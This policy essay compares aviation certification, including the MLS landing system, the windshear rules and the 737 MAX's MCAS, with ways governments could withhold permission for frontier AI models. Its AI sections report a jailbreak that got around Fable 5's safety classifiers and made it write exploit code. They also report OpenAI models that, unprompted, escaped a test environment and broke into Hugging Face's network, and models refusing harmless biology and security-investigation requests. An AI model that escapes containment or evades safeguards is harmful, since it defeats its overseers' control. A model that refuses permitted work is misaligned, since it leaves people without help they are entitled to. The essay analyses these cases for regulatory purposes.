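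Meanwhile, the FAA improved ILS. It replaced vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics, and the average time between equipment failures in one main component rose from 5,337 to 8,897 hours. It also found ways to reuse frequencies. The forecast that justified MLS in 1969 had assumed rapid growth in air traffic, but by 1980 the relevant flights had grown only about half as much as predicted. In 1978, GAO had reported that civil and military users expected existing systems to meet all but their most demanding needs through the 1990s.

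The choice of MLS did harm before any station in the first contract was working. In 1982 the FAA stopped installing new ILS equipment because it expected MLS to replace it. In the late 1980s, over 200 of the 824 airports served by regional and commuter airlines still had no precision landing system. These airlines supported MLS partly because they needed some kind of landing aid and the FAA had stopped supplying ILS, which already worked.

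### Satellites and the end of the MLS plan

By 1992 MLS had a rival in the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS receivers could guide aircraft throughout a flight, so many airlines were already installing them or planning to. If GPS could also guide landings, airlines would not need to buy separate MLS receivers. One satellite-based system might serve every runway at an airport, while each MLS normally served only one end of one runway.

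GPS was not ready for precision landings, which require accuracy to within a few feet, because its civilian signal was accurate to only 100 metres. The FAA had dismissed satellites in a 1990 document justifying MLS, when its research on them was only beginning. GAO thought developing MLS was prudent but called the decision to replace ILS with it premature. It recommended funding all the alternatives until the FAA could compare them. In June 1994 the FAA cancelled MLS in favour of satellites and the existing ILS, as GAO later recorded.

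The United States then had to persuade other countries to change course. It planned to use a 1995 ICAO meeting in Montreal to press them to keep ILS for as long as possible, Kieran Daly reported in Flight International. Some European countries still wanted MLS for landings in very low visibility. They thought satellites might not be able to guide those landings until 2015, up to 14 years later than the Americans believed.

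The meeting dropped the deadline because, according to ICAO (2003), a move from ILS to any single global system no longer seemed realistic. ICAO kept ILS as an international standard, supported MLS only at airports that needed it and could justify the cost, and encouraged research on satellites. Daly noted that international airlines might now need different equipment for different airports. ICAO also encouraged a multi-mode receiver, one unit that could use several landing systems.

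MLS proved useful mainly at London's Heathrow airport. British Airways equipped 29 aircraft at first and found that MLS allowed a 20 percent higher landing rate in poor visibility, as FlightGlobal reported. The engineers who designed MLS had been right about this advantage. But Heathrow closed its system in 2017, and few other airports had enough fog and traffic to justify one.

The American replacement was also slower than promised. In 2007 the FAA cut funding for its local-area system, which corrects GPS signals near an airport. *FAA cuts LAAS funding, leaving program in limbo* (AIN, 2007) quotes a long-time industry observer who called the cut "very damaging to U.S. leadership and credibility", because the United States had persuaded ICAO to adopt MLS and then to drop it for satellites. For most airports, the cheapest option had been to keep ILS.

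MLS met several of the seven conditions. Engineers could measure its accuracy, ground and airborne equipment had to work together, and ICAO's members had agreed to use it. But no accident had made the existing system look unacceptable and, more importantly, no rule required airlines to use MLS. Its history also suggests an eighth condition, that the first buyers should benefit before everyone else has bought the equipment.

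A rule requiring MLS receivers might have solved the adoption problem, but airlines would have spent billions of dollars on equipment that satellites might soon have made redundant. The FAA could abandon MLS fairly easily because so few aircraft carried it. The specification has proved harder to remove. CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), a notice from Fiji's aviation authority, shows that an ICAO amendment adopted in March 2026 still updates the wording of the MLS provisions.

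### A mandate that left room for better equipment

In 1988 the FAA began to mandate another kind of warning device, for windshear, and in 1990 it amended the rule to allow for a technology still under development. Windshear is a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. In a microburst, a strong downward current that spreads out near the ground, an aircraft first meets a headwind that raises its airspeed, then a tailwind that can leave it too slow to stay in the air. In 1985 windshear brought down a Delta airliner approaching Dallas, killing 137 people.

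The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements* (1988) required airlines to train their pilots and to install two kinds of equipment on turbine-powered aircraft by January 1991. One warned the crew of windshear, and the other guided them in flying out of it. The available warning systems were reactive, detecting windshear only once the aircraft was in it. Manufacturers were developing predictive systems that would detect it ahead of the aircraft, so that the crew could avoid it.

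Delta worried that requiring reactive systems would discourage work on predictive ones. Turbulence Prediction Systems, a company with an interest in the new technology, similarly objected to the installation schedule. Airlines had to equip a set percentage of their aircraft by each date, so they would have to commit to reactive systems before predictive ones reached the market.

The FAA responded in April 1990 with *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990). An airline could now satisfy the rule with an approved predictive system once one became available. It could also ask for an extension to 1993, to match the new TCAS II timetable, and follow its own approved schedule instead of the fixed percentages. Technicians could then install both systems while the aircraft was apart.

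The FAA refused to give automatic extensions to airlines that tested predictive systems, and it still required certification for every such system. The NTSB had warned that a predictive system might miss a microburst descending directly in front of the aircraft. The FAA certified the first predictive systems, which used weather radar, in the mid-1990s.

Congress had also tried to leave room for progress by requiring TCAS II to be upgradable to a particular successor, TCAS III, but TCAS III never came into use. The windshear amendment described what the later equipment had to do and left its design open. This was easier for windshear because the equipment did not have to coordinate with equipment on other aircraft.

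The pilots' union wanted guidance systems to be upgradable. The FAA left room for better devices but declined to require upgrades whenever new systems became available, because of the cost. It expected airlines to install better equipment as the old units wore out. It also exempted many older aircraft from the guidance requirement because their instruments were not digital. Installing the equipment would have meant a major refit and a new certification for aircraft that might have only five to ten years left in service.

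### Why a new version can keep old rules

That exemption was for aircraft that would soon retire, but the FAA makes similar allowances for new versions of old designs, which may fly for decades. If the FAA decides that a change is not significant, the manufacturer can keep to earlier rules. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. Even then, earlier rules can apply to parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer rule would add little to safety or be impractical. The resulting aircraft has a mixed certification basis, with new rules for some parts and old rules for others.

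A sound argument for this is that parts that have flown safely for millions of hours have evidence behind them that a new design lacks. DeSantis describes how regulators grounded the Boeing 787, an entirely new design, in January 2013 after two serious battery failures. It was the first grounding of an airliner model since the DC-10 in 1979. The FAA had considered the risks of the 787's lithium-ion batteries in 2007, before the aircraft flew.

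The Boeing 737 supports the other side of the argument. The FAA certified the first version in 1967 and the 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a version of its A320 with new, more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but that would have taken years longer to reach airlines.

The rules for derivative aircraft made it easier for Boeing to update the 737. Boeing could keep much of the existing structure and many of its systems without having to show that they met the latest rules. Pilots qualified on the previous 737 could also move to the MAX with little training. According to a House committee's 2020 investigation, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. Boeing also had reasons unrelated to certification. It already had a factory,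 suppliers and loyal customers for the 737, and the new engines would provide most of the fuel savings.

The 737 MAX's cockpit alerts show how a derivative aircraft can keep an older design. In a modern airliner, a central system displays fault messages and distinguishes urgent warnings from less serious ones. DeSantis notes that the 767 that TWA flew to Paris in 1985 had such a system. The 737 MAX, certified 32 years later, still relied on an older arrangement of warning lights and separate alerts. The FAA had updated its rule on crew alerting in 2010, but Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical on the MAX, and the FAA allowed exceptions.

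### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let private engineers make some of its findings that part of a design complies with the rules. For a large manufacturer, it authorizes a unit inside the company to check drawings, witness tests and make these findings. The unit's members represent the FAA when they make findings, but they work for the manufacturer. The FAA decides which findings to delegate.

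Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. The FAA therefore had to choose what to examine itself, and it could choose well only if Boeing told it which features were new, what they did and how they had changed.

One new feature was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and were mounted farther forward and higher. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engines produced extra lift that made the controls feel lighter than the rules allowed. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down.

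MCAS was first designed for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of the nose to the airflow and the acceleration force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing removed the acceleration condition and let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it used only one of the two sensors that measured the nose angle.

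The change turned MCAS from a minor function into one that could overpower the crew if a single sensor failed. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification plan was adequate.

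The training officials had meanwhile agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials about the system. One of the pilots stood trial for fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation and counter it within about four seconds. The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

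On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew faced several alerts at once, which Boeing had not considered when estimating how quickly pilots would react. After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

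The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people. Within days, China, the European Union and many other countries had grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March. It did not allow the aircraft to return to service until November 2020.

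Both sets of rules contributed to this failure. Because the MAX was a derivative, engineers and regulators could treat MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft instead of examining its effect on the whole design. Delegation made it easier for important information to stay inside Boeing. Even without delegation, the FAA might have missed the danger, because its engineers would still have depended on Boeing to tell them that MCAS had changed.

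The revised reversal logic of TCAS II had to pass a committee's checks before anyone installed it. MCAS, by contrast, belonged to one company and one model of aircraft, so no committee had to agree on its logic.

### The 2020 law and the exemption

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control. The agency must now approve the people who serve in a manufacturer's unit, and it may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act also protects employees who report problems.

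These provisions address what went wrong in the certification of MCAS. They still depend partly on the manufacturer recognizing that a feature is critical and reporting it honestly, though the penalties for concealment are now clearer.

The law also required the FAA to work with other countries on reforming the rule for derivative aircraft, which are new versions of old designs, so that authorities would consider a change's effect on the whole aircraft. It barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless the aircraft had a modern crew-alerting system. This gave Boeing two years to finish certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, with the older cockpit.

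Boeing missed the deadline. It argued that pilots who flew several versions of the MAX would be safer if every version had the same alerts, and suggested it might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not change the law. Relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed an exemption. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 law.

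In return, Congress required two improvements, which Boeing must also make to MAX aircraft already in service. One is an additional source of data on the angle of the nose to the airflow. The other is a way for the crew to silence a false stall or overspeed warning. These address important problems in the two crashes, but they do not replace the old alerting system.

Boeing's argument about common cockpits had some merit, because pilots can make mistakes when they move between different sets of alerts. The designers of ACAS Xa kept TCAS II's altitude limits for a similar reason. But the argument becomes stronger with every aircraft that has the old design. If familiarity is always enough to justify an exception, a manufacturer can keep an outdated cockpit as long as it sells new versions of the same aircraft.

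### The case for delegation

In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the agency would have trouble finding that many people who understood the newest materials, engines and software, because the engineers who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it.

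Delegation also spares the regulator routine work. A large airliner requires thousands of findings, and many concern familiar parts that engineers can test by established methods. If FAA staff checked every seat attachment, they would have less time for a new flight-control system. Company engineers can also examine a design while it is still being drawn and faults are much easier to correct.

The weakness is that these engineers may have to delay a project their employer badly wants to finish. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House committee, 39 percent of the respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. Stronger legal protection may help them resist, but the FAA still needs enough specialists of its own to decide which findings to keep and to revisit that decision when a manufacturer changes the design. It was reasonable to treat MCAS as a minor system when it could move the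 stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, but the FAA needed to look again when Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

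## Where permission can be refused for an AI system

An aircraft manufacturer needs the regulator's approval before it can sell an airliner. No US federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The government can still restrict the chips needed to train a model, bar some customers from using it, or refuse to buy it. In June 2026, a restriction on foreign customers took two models out of service worldwide.

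### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and only a few companies design them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can refuse to license the export of these chips. It also keeps an Entity List of organisations, most of them foreign, that exporters need a licence to supply.

The Commerce Department doesn't always refuse permission. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

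A developer that cannot buy chips can rent access to them, as Chinese companies did through data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department addressed this loophole with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company that the department's agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. At the start of December, members of Congress were trying to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

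Chip controls can slow a foreign developer, but they are a poor way to make developers adopt a particular safety design. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports before anyone knows what model the chips will train. An American company that installs the chips in a domestic data centre needs no export licence. It needs permits for the building and its power supply, but those don't cover how the model behaves.

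A 2024 Senate bill sponsored by Mitt Romney would have required owners of the most advanced data centres used for AI training to report their identities and the locations of their facilities to the government. It would also have required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

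In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it to a small group of organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous.

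Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around part of this protection. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce. The letter barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad.

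According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The letter was an "is informed" notice. Exporters usually consult published rules to find out whether they need a licence, but Commerce can also tell a single company that a particular export requires one. The controls applied to people inside the United States because the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, known as a "deemed export".

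It is uncertain whether these rules apply to a model that customers use over the internet. The customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review asks whether the company has then exported anything. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the dispute ended without a court ruling on the question. Another developer might go to court, or verify its users' nationality and continue serving Americans. Verifying nationality would be difficult if its customers build the model into their own products, because those products may send requests on behalf of foreign employees.

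### What changed before Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic first worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognizes the technique in Amazon's report. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier succeeds in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

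The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security risks and fix them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

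Neither Commerce nor Anthropic has identified a published standard that Fable 5 failed in June or had to meet before it could return. The 99 percent figure is a test result, and nobody has said that 95 percent would have been too low. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but he gave no measure of alignment. An airline, by contrast, knows the target shutdown rate before it applies for a 180-minute ETOPS limit.

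The seriousness of the original problem is also disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable 5 away from its users but left the ability that worried the government available in other models.

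Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and most of the public technical evidence comes from the company. Officials could also reasonably worry more about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards than about the same flaw in a weaker model, because Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to greater capabilities. The Next Web mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw, but that explanation rests on anonymous sources.

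Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. This resembles the committee work behind an aviation standard, except that Commerce acted before the committee existed.

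### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Commerce sent its letter, President Trump had signed an order that explicitly avoided licensing. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days.

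Section 3 of the order sets up the voluntary scheme, and section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including export control. Commerce's letter was therefore consistent with the wording of the order, even though it required a licence for two new models.

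The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, but after June they had a strong reason to cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, and released it more widely in July. The order gave the government no power to demand this, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight. The FAA's 1985 circular on twin-engine flights was not binding either, but it had put similar pressure on airlines.

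Airlines could read the FAA's circular, but the administration had still not published its AI framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

Secrecy also makes it harder to detect favouritism. The order lets the government help choose which partners receive a model early, but gives no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In August five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could appeal. They argued in their letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) that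 customers might turn to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones without notice.

### Release rules in Europe and China

The European Union has a clearer power over release, but it applies mainly after a model is on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching, or becoming certain to reach, 10^25 training operations. The Act presumes that a model this large could pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need a certificate to release it.

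Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can avoid these powers by staying out of the European market, but would lose many customers.

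China's system is closer to prior approval, because in practice the regulator decides whether a public chatbot can launch. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion.

China also has numerical tests. A 2024 technical document calls for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should. Without the second limit, a model could pass by refusing everything. The public record of the Fable 5 agreement contains no such limit, and Fable 5's users complained that it refused questions it should have answered. But China's tests mostly cover what a model says, including on politics, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into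 computers. Companies can avoid the filing requirement by not offering the service to the Chinese public.

### Government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy from an AI company. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused Pentagon contract terms allowing their use for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

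This is a weak chokepoint because a developer can still sell to other customers. Anthropic kept its restrictions, released new models to the public and reached a valuation of $965 billion. A purchasing rule would have more influence if the developer depended on government work or if contractors preferred to use one model for all their projects.

A buyer can also use its purchasing power against a safety restriction. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use the models, but four months later Commerce demanded stronger safeguards. Airlines don't usually face conflicting demands from two agencies over their equipment, because the FAA alone decides whether it is airworthy.

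### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several American proposals would replace improvised powers with a law written for AI. They differ in when the government could refuse permission and how much it would have to prove.

| Proposal | When the government could act | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Before release, during a 90-day review | Safeguards against extreme risks, with a presumption of approval | Office in the Commerce Department |
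| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Before release | Compliance with a government testing programme | Energy Department |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | During development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary |
| Amodei's proposal, 2026 | Before or after release | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Government, after independent tests |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Before or after release | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |

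The 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is the closest to a type certificate. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Their developers would have to give the Energy Department whatever code, data and model weights it requested, and would be fined $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

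Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the FAA as a model for regulating AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory tests for large AI models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could run the tests or authorize and inspect private organizations to do so. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of these risks and with protection against arbitrary decisions.

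Under a bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October, independent evaluators who found that a model posed an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

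Anthropic's bill would require the government to convince a judge that a model is dangerous, whereas a manufacturer seeking a type certificate has to convince the regulator that its design is safe. The power is therefore more like grounding an aircraft than certifying one. This burden of proof would also make a repeat of the events of June much less likely. If Anthropic was right that other models could write the same exploit, Commerce would have struggled to show that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

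Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their models.

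By 1 December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and preserve stricter state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to introduce them again in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down and could veto a bill he thought would do so.

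### Whether approval would protect the largest companies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* raises the similar concern that only a few models would get through an approval process.

It is reasonable to worry that testing requirements would favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers and get to know what evaluators expect. The twin-engine rules gave Boeing and Airbus this kind of advantage over newcomers.

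Supporters can answer that the proposals exempt small developers. Amodei's tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power, and a company that can afford to train a model that large can probably afford to have it tested. He would also let private organisations run the tests, so one office need not do them all, although the government would keep the power to block a release. Government intervention also does not always help established companies. The June order disabled Anthropic's best models the same month the company filed to sell shares to the public.

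This answers only part of the objection. A threshold protects a challenger while its models are small, but the challenger reaches it at about the time it becomes a serious competitor. A rule that required classifiers like Fable 5's would also favor companies that run their models on their own servers, because developers that publish their models could not comply. Anthropic and OpenAI sell most access to their models through their own servers or those of large cloud companies. A rule that measured only how much harm a model could help someone do would be fairer, but many published models might still fail it.

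### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and after that no authority can recall them.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and change its safeguards in 18 days because the model ran on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, users could have kept running the old version. They could also have run it without the separate classifiers and trained it further to stop it refusing requests. American export rules generally do not cover software that is already public, so publishing a model can put it beyond the legal power that Commerce used in June, as well as beyond the department's practical control.

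The FAA can ground an aircraft after sales begin because it has a register of owners, and an airliner is hard to hide. Nobody keeps a similar register for copies of an open AI model. The European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, and large websites would presumably remove it, but private copies would remain.

Refusal before publication therefore matters more for open models than for hosted ones. A regulator that approves a hosted model by mistake can reverse the decision, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, but it cannot recall dangerous weights once a developer has published them. Even a strict American rule would not stop a developer in another country from publishing a similarly capable model. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Fable 5 exploit, came from a Chinese company that publishes weights.

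Refusing permission for open models has a drawback, because they let researchers examine a system directly and let customers keep using it whatever a government or supplier decides. Customers who lost Fable 5 overnight had a practical reason to value that continued access.

### Models still under test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models, without being told to, escaped from their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

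A certificate required only for release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The European and Chinese rules have much the same gap. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and China's measures exclude development that does not serve the Chinese public. The June executive order would not have prevented it either, because its review period comes shortly before release.

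Strong safeguards on released models made it harder to respond to the breach. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests.

Aviation regulators require an experimental certificate before the first flight because testing is dangerous. A similar certificate for AI could specify the purpose of an evaluation, the tools and network connections available to the model, and who must be able to stop it.

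AI tests are harder to contain and observe than test flights. An aircraft can fly only as far as its fuel allows, and people on the ground can see it. A model is usually confined by software during a test, and at OpenAI that software failed. Before allowing a test, the regulator would need evidence that the software could contain the model, even one trained to find weaknesses in software. It would also need to know that the test was happening, but a company can run thousands of evaluations in its own data centre without anyone outside noticing. Requiring permission for each one would be unworkable, so a certificate would probably have to cover a whole testing programme, as an experimental certificate covers a series of flights.

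The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering this stage. The bill's "critical safety incidents" include loss of control and theft of model weights, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The power to suspend development could also apply before release. But the government would use that power after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, while the FAA issues an experimental certificate before the aircraft flies.

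## What a certificate could fix in an AI system

A regulator that can refuse permission still has to decide what a developer must do to get it. The Commerce Department could force Fable 5 out of service in June 2026 without citing a published standard. The FAA has both the power to refuse and published standards. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Engineers can test both requirements. An AI regulator would need requirements this concrete, and it could choose the wrong ones even if nobody disputed its authority.

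### The Certified Safe scheme

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft type certification, would give this job to a new Federal AI Administration, which could sit inside the Energy Department. The scheme would cover any model a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | An estimate of the computing it will use | Decides whether the scheme applies |
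| Before training | The design, data, timetable, predicted abilities and security measures | Authorizes training |
| Training | Test results at intervals, and a plan of experiments | Compares results with predictions and writes the requirements for release |
| Showing compliance | Evidence for each requirement | Repeats some experiments, then approves or refuses release |
| After release | Incident reports and periodic tests | Inspects, and can fine the developer or revoke approval |

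The training stage has no close equivalent in aviation, because an airliner does not gain unexpected abilities during assembly. The developer would save copies of the model during training and predict how well each would score on tests. Overestimating the scores would mean paying for unnecessary security, while underestimating them might lead the regulator to pause the work. A pause could also be justified if a model matched the best existing ones only a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further.

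While training continued, the regulator would write the certification basis, the list of requirements for that model. Many would be standard, but the regulator could add special conditions for a novel feature, as happens with aircraft. The Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions. For instance, if a model turned out to be able to use the internet by itself, the regulator might require it to obey the robots.txt files that set out which pages of a website automated programs may visit.

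The regulator would have full access to the finished model and could keep secret which experiments it planned to repeat. Approval would cover only the uses named in a "deployment card". A developer that retrained the model to fix a failure would have to repeat a large share of the tests.

*Certified Safe* grades twelve obstacles to the scheme and rates five as deep. Companies might secretly use an unapproved model internally, the computing threshold might lose its meaning, and the process might slow American developers too much. The other two are the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements and the difficulty of proving that a model meets each one, neither of which more legal power would solve.

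Several things have changed since 2024. The 10^26 threshold came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, though the Hawley–Blumenthal bill later used the same figure. The proposal expected a new generation of models every one to two years, which would leave months for each review. But in 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in 18 days by training a separate classifier. *Certified Safe* concentrates on the model itself. The deployment card could list such safeguards, but the regulator would have to review them much faster than the proposal assumed.

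The proposal would have developers run dangerous experiments in a protected environment, but OpenAI's models escaped from one in July 2026.

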